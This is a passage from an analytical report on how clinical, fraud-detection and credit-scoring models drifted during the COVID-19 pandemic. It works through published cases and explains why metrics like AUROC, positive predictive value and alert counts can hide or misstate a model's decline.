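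Some of those patients were probably healthy and did not need tests. To estimate how many tests were missing because of the pandemic, Parikh and colleagues used data from before March 2020 to predict who would normally have had one. They expected tests for 81.2% of the later visits and found them for 75.9%, so about five visits in every hundred lacked an expected test. If the patients at those visits had a 7% risk of death and the others without tests had a 1.5% risk, the true risk for all patients without tests would be 2.7%, and the model's scores for them would be too low by almost half.

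Five visits in a hundred are too few to explain the whole loss of sensitivity. If these patients died at the average rate, they accounted for about 5% of deaths. Losing every prompt the model would otherwise have produced for them would reduce sensitivity by about three percentage points, but the observed fall was 16.5. The increase in visits without tests also explains only about 0.9 points of the 2.2-point fall in average predicted risk. Patients who did have tests scored lower than before too. Telemedicine, which the preprint names as a second contributor, can explain only about 0.2 points, because remote visits scored only 0.9 points lower than in-person ones and made up about a quarter of the total.

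Patient selection may explain part of the rest. According to the preprint's detailed methods, the sensitivity comparison excludes patients who appeared in both periods. Patients in the later group had therefore not visited between January 2019 and February 2020. Many were presumably new to the clinics and had few earlier tests on file, while the earlier group could include people treated there for years. Sensitivity might have been lower in the later group even without a pandemic, especially at a patient's first visit. When the researchers used a random visit instead, sensitivity fell by 11.7 points, a smaller but still substantial drop.

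The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more measured than the preprint. It reports a substantial and sustained decline in the algorithm's ability to identify high-risk patients, but no marked decline in its calibration or overall discrimination.

These findings are compatible. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score fell by a fifth, AUROC would stay the same, but fewer patients would reach the 10% threshold. Calibration can also hold if deaths become rarer along with the predictions. Here the average prediction fell by 17% and observed mortality by 14%. Even a perfectly calibrated model loses sensitivity at a fixed threshold when patients' risks fall, because a larger share of deaths then occurs among people whose true risk is below 10%.

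The study is therefore good evidence that the clinics got fewer prompts for patients who went on to die, but weaker evidence that the model had become worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. This drop in prompts matters more to a clinic that relies on them, and a team that monitored only AUROC and calibration would have missed it.

The Pennsylvania researchers found the decline by analyzing stored data. They posted the preprint on 1 March 2022, and the journal version followed in November. The preprint does not mention anyone noticing the problem in 2020. The clinics could have seen the drop in the share of flagged visits that summer without waiting to see which patients died. But the drop, like the surge of sepsis alerts, could have meant either that the model was missing sick patients or that fewer of the patients were sick.

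### Why a count of flagged veterans cannot change

The VA has even less information for detecting such errors, because it uses the CAN score as a ranking. The underlying model is a logistic regression built on data from 2016 and introduced in January 2019. Software converts each veteran's probability into a percentile from 0 to 99, and several VA programmes treat a score of 90 or more as high-risk. This fixes the alert rate at 10%, and the same veterans would be flagged even if every estimated probability halved.

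Kolla and colleagues used the original model to recalculate the December scores of all veterans in VA primary care for each year from 2016 to 2020. They then checked who had died or entered hospital by the following March. The data cover 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The figures below are calculated from the paper's published percentages, so rounding can make them differ from the paper's own figures by about 0.1 points.

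| Scores from December | Flagged | Died or entered hospital | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.0% | 3.8% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 10.0% | 3.1% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 10.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 14.2% |

A chart of the number of flagged veterans would have been flat throughout the pandemic, because the top tenth has a fixed number of places. Meanwhile, the share of flagged veterans who did not die or enter hospital rose from about 82% to 86%. When fewer veterans die or enter hospital but the same number are flagged, false positives can increase even if the model ranks people as well as before.

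Changes in the inputs would have been visible. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly between 2016 and 2020, mostly in the final year. They included office visits, telehealth, hospital stays, vital signs and blood tests. Recorded illness also fell in 2020. The share of veterans with a recorded dementia diagnosis dropped from 4.4% to 3.9%, although their average age did not change. Missed diagnoses or the deaths of sick veterans may explain this drop.

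But when the researchers rebuilt the model without the shifted inputs, its performance declined just as much. A large change in an input is therefore not necessarily the cause of a model's errors.

### Rarer outcomes or worse ranking

The change in outcomes explains why removing inputs did not help. With a fixed share of people flagged, positive predictive value depends on two quantities:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × outcome rate / share flagged

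Sensitivity hardly changed between the 2016 and 2020 scores, while the outcome rate fell by about a fifth. With the 2016 sensitivity and the 2020 outcome rate, positive predictive value would have been 14.4%, almost exactly the actual 2020 value. Nearly all of the four-point fall in positive predictive value therefore came from hospitalisations and deaths becoming rarer, which no choice of inputs could have prevented.

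To assess the effect of the pandemic itself, Kolla and colleagues compare the 2019 scores with the 2020 scores. By their figures, sensitivity fell from 50.2% to 48.0% and positive predictive value from 15.7% to 14.3%. If sensitivity had stayed at 50.2%, the rarer outcomes alone would have lowered positive predictive value to 14.9%. Lower sensitivity accounts for the remaining 0.6 percentage points of the decline.

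Sensitivity probably did fall, although the 95% interval for the change includes zero, running from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 0.3. The researchers expect their intervals to be too wide because they calculated them from samples smaller than the full population. More than 160,000 veterans died or entered hospital after each set of scores, and with that many cases, chance would normally move a share near 50% by only about a third of a point. The fall looks more like a return to normal than a deterioration, because sensitivity was unusual in 2019 and had been between 47% and 49% in each of the three years before.

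The 2019 scores are also an awkward baseline because their outcomes run into March 2020. The outcome rate had already fallen by a fifth from the previous year. The pandemic can hardly explain all of this, because if the 90 days ended in late March and events halved from the middle of that month, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth. A change in recording or in hospital practice may have contributed. Positive predictive value fell by 2.7 points over the same year, and sensitivity rose by almost three points. A manager watching only positive predictive value would have been misled, as in Southampton, but in the opposite direction.

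The model's average predicted probability for December 2020 was 3.7%, but the observed rate was 3.0%. Kolla and colleagues found the predictions miscalibrated in the groups with the highest predicted risk, while the AUROC remained stable. Recalibration could correct the probabilities, but the usual methods don't change how veterans rank by risk, so the VA would still flag the same people.

The percentile threshold also kept the change from showing in a measure of care quality. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. In the researchers' version of this measure, the share was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020, which looks stable. But among the veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%, so the measure no longer described the same kind of patient. Visits for those who did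 neither were not necessarily a mistake, since palliative care can help people who live much longer than 90 days, and good care may itself keep someone out of hospital.

A team from the University of Pennsylvania, the VA and other institutions did this analysis between January 2023 and December 2024 and published it in August 2025. The paper does not identify anyone who noticed the change when it happened. It also cannot show in which month performance changed, because each veteran had only one score per year. The VA could have calculated the lower positive predictive value for the 2019 scores in the spring of 2020, as soon as the 90 days were over.

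### When AUROC hardly moves

Rarer outcomes cannot explain every fall in precision. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) predicted deaths around the time of surgery at a university hospital in Munich. They built their models for research, so the predictions did not affect patient care. They trained the first models on operations up to March 2020 and tested them on later ones.

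For the better of the two model types, AUROC fell from 0.951 before the pandemic to 0.914 in April and May 2020. The area under the precision-recall curve (essentially average precision) fell from 0.144 to 0.074. Mortality rose from 0.8% before the pandemic to 1.0% in the first wave, which should have raised the area under the precision-recall curve, as more frequent admissions did in Southampton.

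AUROC moves little here because deaths are so rare. The first wave had 22 deaths and 2,229 survivors. An AUROC of 0.914 means that the average patient who died ranked below about 190 survivors, compared with about 110 at the earlier AUROC. A doctor working down the list from the top would therefore have to review many more patients to find the same patients who died.

With only 22 deaths, the study is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect. The published 95% interval for the lower precision-recall figure, 0.064 to 0.086, is about as wide as one calculated using all 2,251 patients as the sample size, but the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of deaths. The same calculation with 22 cases gives an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28, which includes the pre-pandemic value. The second type of model had an equally low result, but the team tested it on the same 22 deaths, so it offers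 little independent support.

The decline was less striking at a fixed threshold. Sensitivity went from 72% to 77%, with an interval from 55% to 92%, so there is no sign that the model missed more deaths. The clearest change was an increase in false alarms, as specificity fell from 92.7% to 89.4% and positive predictive value from 8.6% to 6.7%. Missed care does not obviously explain the decline, since a larger share of patients had blood tests on file in the first wave than before the pandemic. First-wave patients were also older and sicker, and more of them came in as emergencies. The researchers reported the decline in April 2023.

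### An existing index on a new disease

Hospitals can also use a model on patients whose disease did not exist when the model was built. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the same company as the sepsis model, estimates whether a hospital patient will soon need intensive care or die. Epic developed it on data from 2012 to 2016, and many US hospitals used it for COVID-19 patients although no peer-reviewed study had tested it on any patients.

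In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, Singh, Valley and colleagues tested the index on 392 COVID-19 hospitalisations at Michigan between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 (26%), the patient needed intensive care or mechanical ventilation, or died. Michigan had calculated the index since late 2018 without showing it to clinicians, so nobody could have prevented a predicted outcome by acting on the score.

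The index's AUROC was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.84. At a threshold of 68.8, it flagged 14% of hospitalisations, and 74% of those patients deteriorated. Half of the correct warnings came at least 24 hours in advance. But sensitivity was only 39%, so in about 63 of the 103 cases of deterioration, the patient had not reached the threshold beforehand. The team chose the threshold using these same patients' results, so it might perform worse at another hospital.

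Low scores were not very reassuring either. The study identified patients whose index stayed below 37.9 during their first 48 hours as candidates for a less intensive ward or a field hospital, but one in ten of them later deteriorated. A hospital that relied on the score alone would have moved some of these patients to less intensive care before they got worse.

None of this shows that COVID-19 broke the index. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* would be the natural comparison, and 

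that meta-analysis arrives at the same AUROC of 0.79 across 542,983 hospital encounters, nearly all from studies not restricted to COVID-19. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports 0.803 for the index in 607 encounters with COVID-19 patients, reasonably consistent with its results in other patients. The inputs may explain why the index held up. They include oxygen saturation and the need for extra oxygen, which are signs of failing lungs whatever the cause.

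Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers evaluate individual scores or whole hospital stays. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 general patients and found acceptable discrimination for individual scores but poor discrimination for whole stays. The Michigan figure of 0.79 is for whole stays, so the index may have ranked COVID-19 patients better than it ranked general patients elsewhere.

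The high positive predictive value is due in large part to how often COVID-19 patients deteriorated. In the comparison of 607 COVID-19 encounters with other patients, deterioration occurred in 20.6% of the COVID-19 encounters and 4.21% of the others. The Michigan results imply that the index wrongly flagged about 5% of patients who did not deteriorate. With the same error rates and an outcome rate of 4.21%, positive predictive value would be about 26% instead of 74%. This is the reverse of the CAN effect. A hospital that adopted the threshold because of its results in COVID-19 patients would have seen a larger share of false alarms once its wards returned to normal.

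The Michigan researchers reported their results much sooner than the other teams. *Validating a widely implemented deterioration index model among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Singh, 2020), an early version of their study, covers admissions up to 7 April and was public by early June 2020. They could work quickly partly because outcomes came soon. Half of the patients who deteriorated did so within two and a half days of admission, whereas the cancer model's predictions take 180 days to check.

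### Starting from the patients who died

A hospital that reviews only flagged patients can measure its model's positive predictive value, but it can't find the cases the model missed. To find those, it has to list the patients who died or deteriorated and check which of them the model had flagged beforehand.

Such a review can be fairly small if the decline is large. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 58.8% to 42.3%, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 145 deaths from each period. Detecting a fall from 50.2% to 48.0% takes about 8,100 from each, which is feasible for the VA but not for a single hospital.

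The cancer clinics could have had a first result before the full 180 days were up. They could have compared patients who died within 30 days of a visit in June 2020 with patients who died within 30 days of a visit in 2019. Both groups need the same 30-day limit because people who die that soon are usually sicker and have higher scores.

Checking patients with sparse records separately also helps, because overall calibration can look fine while the scores for a small group are much too low. If the model gives patients without recent tests an average risk of 1.5% and their true risk is 2.7%, about 1,000 such patients are enough to detect the difference.

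Even this would miss patients who stopped making appointments in March 2020, because the cancer model calculates a score only for patients with an appointment. These patients had no score after that and are missing from the sensitivity figures for June to December. The clinics could find them only by comparing their lists of people in treatment with their lists of recent visits.

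## Judging fraud models when confirmed fraud is reported late

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics had to wait 180 days to check a prediction. A bank that screens card payments for fraud may never learn whether a payment it declined was fraudulent, because the purchase doesn't happen and nobody can later report it as theft or show that it was honest.

### Comparing a payment with past habits

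Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* describes the American Express fraud model as a sequence of decision trees. The trees check, for example, whether the customer has used the shop in the last six months and whether the amount is comparatively high. Together they produce a probability of fraud. If it is above a threshold, the company declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether they made it.

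"Comparatively high" usually means high for that customer. Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, compares a card's spending in the last week or day with its average over six or eight weeks. In the company's example, spending $1,000 in a week triggers no alert for a man who normally spends that much, but it does for a man who normally spends $500 if there are other warning signs, such as several similar payments in quick succession. Some inputs, such as payments to gambling sites, carry the same risk for everyone.

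Thieves tend to spend fast, before the owner reports the card missing, so a sudden change in spending habits is normally useful evidence of theft. In March 2020 many honest customers changed their habits just as suddenly. They went to several unfamiliar supermarkets looking for things to stockpile, spent large sums at once and bought online what they used to buy in person.

In an invented example, 500 payments a week are unusually large first orders from an online shop, and 50 of them are fraudulent. The model correctly gives each such payment a 10% probability of fraud. During lockdown, honest orders of this kind rise from 450 to 1,800 a week. If fraudulent orders stay at 50, the true probability falls to 2.7%, but the model still returns 10%. This change is called concept shift. The bank now stops four times as many honest orders to catch the same 50 fraudulent ones.

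If fraudulent orders also quadruple, the probability stays at 10% and the model is still right, although it produces four times as many alerts. This may be closer to what happened. In *Fraud and Security*, a 2022 American Banker interview, two American Express fraud executives say that spending and fraud both moved online from March 2020. As with the sepsis alerts, counting alerts doesn't show which of the two cases occurred.

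Some false alerts would have stopped without any repair to the model, because customers' profiles update even though the model's trees are fixed. If a customer's weekly spending rises from $500 to $1,000 and stays there, the first week is twice the eight-week average. After four weeks, the average is $750 and the next week exceeds it by only a third. After eight weeks, there is no difference.

Other inputs became more reliable. In PaymentsJournal's *How Has COVID-19 Changed Consumer Behavior* (2020), Robert Capps of NuData, a Mastercard company, says people at home were using the same device, network and location for months. He expected models based purely on transactions to struggle. His company sells products that use these other inputs, but his argument is plausible. If he is right, two banks with the same customers could have had very different experiences, depending on which inputs their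 models used.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes changes in honest customers' behavior, such as those during COVID-19, from changes that fraudsters make because a system has blocked them. Fraudsters adapt in this way almost constantly, so a rise in missed fraud in April 2020 would not by itself show that the pandemic was responsible.

### Late reports and missing outcomes

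When a model lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank usually finds out only when the customer notices the charge and disputes it, which can take weeks. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), card fraud researchers mostly diagnose drift passively, when a system's error rate increases. This method can't detect drift before the disputes arrive.

Suppose a model misses 100 frauds a week and customers report them evenly over the following ten weeks. The bank receives 100 reports a week. If the number of missed frauds suddenly doubles, reports rise by only ten a week, to 110, then 120, and reach 200 after ten weeks. If variation is purely random, a limit set three standard deviations above the average is 130 reports, so the count doesn't cross it until the fourth week.

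The bank can detect the problem sooner by grouping fraud reports by payment date and comparing groups of the same age. Two weeks after an ordinary week of payments, it would have about 20 reports of fraud from that week. Two weeks after the first bad week, it would have about 40, well above a limit of 33. This works only if customers report fraud as quickly as before. People who check their accounts more often in lockdown would report sooner, which would look like an increase in fraud, while overloaded phone lines would delay reports and make fraud appear lower.

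A team can learn of wrongly declined payments much faster, because a customer may answer the text within minutes. It can therefore see an increase in false alarms while it still knows little about missed fraud. In 2020 American Express wanted to add features to its new model to analyze these replies faster. The replies are an incomplete record, though, because some customers ignore the text and pay another way, and a thief who controls the phone can claim to be the customer.

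In this problem, known as selective labels, the model's own decisions determine which outcomes the bank observes. Disputes reveal fraud among approved payments, but not how many declined payments were honest. If the bank records every declined payment as fraud and retrains on those records, the new model learns to repeat the old one's mistakes, which in April 2020 would have included treating first-time online shoppers as fraudsters.

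A bank can approve a small random sample of the payments its model would decline and wait for disputes. If it approves 1 in 100, each sampled payment represents 100 in the estimate. With 1,000 sampled payments and a fraud rate of 10%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The bank pays for the fraud it lets through, so it may want to exclude very large payments, but then it won't learn how many of those are fraudulent.

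### The model American Express held back

The best-known card-fraud case from 2020 concerns a model that was not yet in use. American Express had used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, since 2014. Its next version, Gen X, has more than 1,000 trees. The modeling team felt ready to introduce it in February 2020 and expected to finish by March.

As usual, the team had been running scenarios through the new model before release. When lockdowns began in India and the United States, many of the model's assumptions stopped making sense, and the team decided to overhaul it. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) adds that, in the tests, the new spending patterns would have set off an "inordinate number" of fraud alerts. Tech Brew's account, which draws on interviews with the team, is less specific about the tests, and neither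 account gives a number. New America also attributes a 30% improvement over older systems to the delayed model, but Tech Brew attributes it to the 2014 model.

The overhaul took much longer than planned. From about March to September, testing a single idea could take up to a month, because the team could not get enough computing capacity from Amazon's cloud service. The team worked on weekends, when demand seemed lower. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020 and for all 112 million cards in January 2021. During the first two weeks, a fraud director checked whether telephone staff were receiving complaints and found no major problems.

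This is the company's own account of a model that had not declined any real payments by the spring of 2020. It is evidence that testing before release can stop an unsuitable model, but not that a deployed model failed.

Less information is available about the deployed model. Tech Brew reports that fraud teams in India and the United States worked around the clock and set up manual overrides for types of payment that the older model would probably flag. In the American Banker interview, Nikhil Gupta, one of the two executives, says the company had to retrain its models but did not have to change its strategies or algorithms overnight. The accounts are compatible if the overrides kept the older model usable for the first months. They suggest that staff expected or saw false alarms, but they don't show how many customers the company wrongly declined.

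Overrides also make a model harder to judge afterwards. If staff approve all large grocery payments regardless of score, the number of declines may stay flat while the model's scores get worse. A bank must keep the original scores as well as the final decisions to know whether its model failed.

### Vendors that reported few problems

David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, another maker of fraud detection software, told MIT Technology Review in May 2020 that the company's AI had not been hit too badly (Heaven, 2020, *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*), though the company also appears in accounts of AI failing in the pandemic. Buying expensive items and going to new places tend to raise suspicion, and people did less of both while still using Amazon and Netflix as before. Engineers only had to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and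 power tools, and Excell did not describe rebuilding the models.

Almost three months into the crisis, Feedzai made the stronger claim that alert rates were flat, fraud detection was unchanged and it had not needed to alter any thresholds. Its explanation resembles Excell's: most customers were doing less of what they had done before, and its models score lower activity as less risky. It also argued that a model trained mostly on legitimate payments tends to give unfamiliar ones a low risk score, so missed fraud would be a greater concern than false alarms.

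Feedzai's description is not quite consistent. The company says the number of alerts was very stable although the number of transactions had dropped. If transactions fell by 30% and alerts did not fall at all, the share of payments flagged would have risen by 43%. That higher share could have been correct, because Feedzai also says the amount of fraud stayed the same. But it was too early to claim that detection was unchanged for the most recent payments, since customers would not yet have reported all the fraud among them.

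Neither these companies nor the Bank of England's survey of banks gives a measured rate of false declines or fraud alerts for March to June 2020. Without figures from a card network, a central bank or a peer-reviewed study, it remains unproven whether card-fraud models failed or kept working that spring.

*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023) compares fraud models on online card payments from two countries. A gradient boosting model performed substantially worse on data from 2020 than on data from 2018. Simpler methods that detect unusual payments without using fraud labels were more stable, though mostly less accurate. Changes in fraudsters' tactics over those two years could have contributed to the gradient boosting model's decline, so it can't be attributed to the pandemic.

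Ordinary drift is another possible cause. FICO's *Closing the Gap on Fraud Model Degradation* reports a simulation with data from 2008 and 2009. At ten false positives for each true one, a model built on data from outside the test year found 9% fewer fraudulent accounts than one built on that year's data. A study of 2020 would need to find a larger or more sudden loss than this to show an effect of the pandemic.

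The average could also hide a problem in a particular group. New America suggests, without data, that fraud models may have flagged poorer and nonwhite customers more often because more of them had paid cash in shops and were new to buying online. A bank could check this by comparing false alarms among customers with and without a history of online purchases.

### A review queue with fixed staff

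Many banks have staff review suspicious payments, and a surge of alerts can overwhelm them. Suppose that a model flags 1,100 payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, which is FICO's ratio of ten to one. The staff can review exactly 1,100. Then honest customers change their habits and the alert rate doubles, while the number of payments and the amount of fraud stay the same. Staff start with the highest scores:

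| Score | Fraudulent | Honest, before | Honest, after | Reviewed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 44 | 106 | 556 | 600 of 600 |
| 60 to 79 | 32 | 318 | 768 | 500 of 800 |
| 40 to 59 | 24 | 576 | 776 | 0 of 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 2,100 | 1,100 of 2,200 |

Nobody reviews the lowest group, and staff reach only five-eighths of the middle one. The unreviewed payments include about 36 frauds and 1,064 honest purchases each day. Honest payments with high scores have displaced frauds with lower scores. If staff picked cases at random, they would miss about 50 frauds. If they worked in order of arrival, they would eventually reach every case, but after ten days a new alert would wait ten days for a review.

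If the bank lets through the payments that nobody reviews, it loses the money from 36 frauds a day. If it blocks the card until someone has looked at the case, it locks out 1,064 honest customers a day.

The manager's figures would be misleading too. The number of reviews stays at 1,100 a day, while the number of frauds that reviewers confirm falls from 100 to 64, as if fraud had dropped by about a third. If the bank lets the other 36 through, it will learn about them from disputes weeks later. If it blocks them, it may never learn that they were fraud. The bank can see the problem on the first day from the number of alerts waiting for review.

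Reviewing a random sample of the leftover cases would help, and staff would still catch almost as many frauds. If they gave 50 of their daily reviews to such cases, they would lose about two frauds a day from the middle group and find between one and two others. After a week they would have checked 350 leftover cases, with 11 or 12 frauds among them, enough for a rough estimate of how much fraud was being left out of the queue.

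Bank of America faced a similar surge in the summer of 2020, when customers reported unauthorized transactions on prepaid cards that held unemployment benefits for 12 states. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the bank's response. Until late September, an investigator might check cash machine footage or contact the customer. From 28 September, the bank used an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank rejected it and, with some exceptions, froze the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that determining fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which was "unmanageable" given the volume.

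The bank relied on the filter alone to reject reports from over 100,000 cardholders. The CFPB found that the bank wrongly rejected reports from tens of thousands of Californians. The filter was a set of rules introduced during the pandemic, not an older model failing under new conditions. Customers' reports are also the labels for fraud models, so when the bank automatically rejected genuine reports, its records listed thefts as valid payments. The bank also reversed more than 11,000 earlier decisions that had favored customers. This is outcome redefinition, and a model tested on those records would appear to raise false alarms when it correctly identified a theft.

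### California's suspended unemployment claims

California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had an even larger backlog. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), its staff could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand at the start of the pandemic. From May to July 2020, the department sent them an average of 24,000 a day, mostly because identity details did not match exactly. The backlog peaked at 1.7 million in September. Closer reviews uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff flagged.

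Fraud surged in a new federal program for self-employed workers. The department could not check their claims against employers' payroll records, and a first payment could total several thousand dollars because the program allowed backdated claims. In December 2020 the department hired a Thomson Reuters company to examine nearly 10 million existing claims. The company assigned each one a "fraud score", and the department stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning the claimants. People had to verify their identity through ID.me, an online service, to get their benefits back.

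At least 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims proved legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office adds in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that the workers who filed them received no benefits for several weeks while they restored their claims.

Early reports put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million. In a February 2021 letter published by the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), the department's director says that "fraud detection tools" identified all of them. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that the department sent 1.1 million of these claimants to ID.me. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* also reports 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims, including nearly 2 million that the department had already disqualified.

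An automated screen therefore did flag the claims, but its design is unclear. The department told the California State Auditor that Thomson Reuters compared its data with industry-standard measures of fraud, which could mean a trained model or a list of rules. The screen was new to the department, so there is no earlier performance to compare it with to detect a decline. The number of false flags may simply reflect a low threshold. A later director told CalMatters that the department had set its fraud filters aggressively, "on the high end" of what the technology could do.

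The case shows how easily late and missing outcomes can distort an estimate of accuracy. By 16 February 2021, 415,848 people had verified their identity. If the department had counted everyone else as a fraudster, the screen's positive predictive value would have seemed to be 62%. But at least 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, so the true value can't have been higher than about 45%. It may have been far lower, because in mid-February the department listed only 67,000 of the claims, or 6%, as known or suspected fraud.

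Most of the uncertainty comes from people who did not respond. By mid-February, 450,543 had not opened the email with the instructions, and about 71,000 had given up or been unable to verify their identity. Some were surely fraudsters using stolen identities, but the Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply.

The department also disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic for procedural reasons, almost always because identity documents had not arrived in time or staff had not processed them. About 200,000 of the affected workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78% of their cases. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 78% rate would not apply to all 3.4 million claims, but missing paperwork was clearly poor evidence of fraud.

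The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the department should have given claimants 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. Under that policy, the screen would have made the same errors and fraudsters would have collected another month of benefits, but legitimate claimants who replied in time would have kept their income.

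## Judging credit models when payment relief changes what counts as default

In 2020, US credit files often listed borrowers on payment relief as "current" even if they had not paid. Every loan still had an entry, so lenders had no missing data to warn them, unlike a bank waiting for late fraud reports. Credit scores based on these files rose while people lost their jobs. Banks' loan-loss models erred in the opposite direction, predicting defaults that mostly did not come.

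### How a missed payment disappears from the record

A credit score summarises a borrower's credit file as one number, and a higher number means lower risk. Much of the research on 2020 uses the Equifax Risk Score. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within the next 24 months (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*). The main inputs to such scores are payment history, loan balances and card utilisation, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using.

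Suppose a homeowner with a federally backed mortgage loses her job in April 2020 and gets forbearance, an agreement to suspend payments. Normally, the lender could report the loan as 30 days late, then 60, and by the summer 90, which the score counts as a default. Under the CARES Act, the lender had to report it as current every month. The CFPB explains that if a borrower was already behind when relief began, the lender could not report the loan as further behind. The law also changed the status of every federally held student loan that was not in default to current.

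This affects a scoring model twice, because a missed payment is part of the outcome for an earlier score and an input to a later one. The direction of the error depends on when the lender calculates the score:

| Score calculated | Payment history (input) | Default record (outcome) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relief | Normal | Hides missed payments | Model seems to overestimate risk |
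| Early in relief | Hides missed payments | Hides missed payments | Errors stay invisible |
| Late in relief | Hides missed payments | Normal again | Model underestimates risk |

In the case shown in the first row, a lender can do harm by recalibrating its model. Suppose the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and 100 of them stop paying. If 60 of the 100 are on relief, the files show only 40 defaults, and the model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of 2.5. A lender that recalibrates it to 4% has fitted it to the reporting rule. If half of the 60 still can't pay when relief ends, the true default rate is 7%.

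### Why scores rose during mass unemployment

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. Kowalik and colleagues found that the average household credit score was flat at about 712 until March, then rose seven points by September. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, scores took three years to rise as much. Fox Business' *Average US credit score hits all time high* reports that the average FICO score, a competing measure, also rose seven points in 2020, to 710.

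The lowest credit scores rose most during the pandemic. *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession* (Zhang and Ding, 2024) reports that the score separating the bottom tenth of consumers from the rest rose from 535 in early 2020 to 561 in the second quarter of 2021. In the Great Recession, it fell from 526 to 518. The average score for all consumers rose from 689 at the start of the pandemic to 703 by the second quarter of 2023.

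Economists within the Federal Reserve System disagree about why credit scores rose in 2020. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, conclude that forbearance largely drove the increase. Among people with low scores, delinquency fell most for mortgages and student loans, the two types of debt for which the law required relief. Kowalik and colleagues instead attribute most of the rise to lower card utilisation, since people spent less in lockdown and used government payments to reduce their card debt.

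To measure the effect of relief, Kowalik and colleagues looked for households whose mortgage was listed as current although the balance had not fallen for three months. Missing a quarter's payments lowered a household's score by 11 to 14 points in 2019 and by about one point in 2020. But fewer than 2% of all households were in this position, so even if each of them had lost 13 points, the average score would still have risen by 4.1 points between March and June, instead of 4.4.

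That calculation is convincing for mortgages, but it leaves out student loans, where relief was automatic. It also covers only households that were up to date in March 2020, so it misses borrowers whose late loans became current. Lower card utilisation explains 30% to 45% of the increase in scores, and student loan relief may well explain part of the rest. Goodman and colleagues rely on timing and on comparisons between types of debt, and do not estimate how many points relief added.

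Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports a New York Fed analysis in which scores rose by 14 points for homeowners who took forbearance and by seven for other mortgage borrowers. But in the study by Kowalik and colleagues, households that stopped paying did slightly worse than those that kept paying. The omission of late loans may also explain this apparent contradiction, since the New York Fed's group probably included borrowers who had been behind before relief and whose files improved when their loans became current.

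The two explanations call for different repairs. Forbearance made credit records inaccurate about who was paying, which is outcome redefinition. A lender can correct this for its own loans by checking who actually paid. Card debt really did fall, but if the cause was a few months of lockdown and government payments, a low balance was a weaker sign of future reliability than the same balance in 2019. That would be concept shift, which correcting the records can't fix.

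### Whether scores still ranked borrowers

Higher scores do not by themselves show that a model ranks borrowers any worse. The best available evidence on ranking comes from Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan*, who calculated delinquency rates for the third quarter of 2023 in two ways. They first grouped borrowers by updated scores, then by the scores the same people had at the end of 2019. Each cell gives the share of balances at least 30 days late, followed by the group's share of all balances:

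| | Auto loans, updated scores | Auto loans, 2019 scores | Credit cards, updated scores | Credit cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 15.2% of 16.9% | 10.4% of 24.0% | 15.4% of 8.2% | 9.5% of 13.3% |
| Near-prime (620 to 719) | 2.6% of 28.5% | 2.5% of 31.6% | 5.3% of 30.6% | 4.4% of 34.2% |
| Prime (720 or more) | 0.3% of 54.6% | 0.4% of 44.4% | 1.0% of 61.2% | 1.4% of 52.4% |

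Driscoll and colleagues examined why subprime auto delinquency had risen from 12% to 15% since 2019. Many borrowers had moved out of the subprime group, and those who remained were riskier on average, so the subprime rate overstated how much borrowers in general were struggling.

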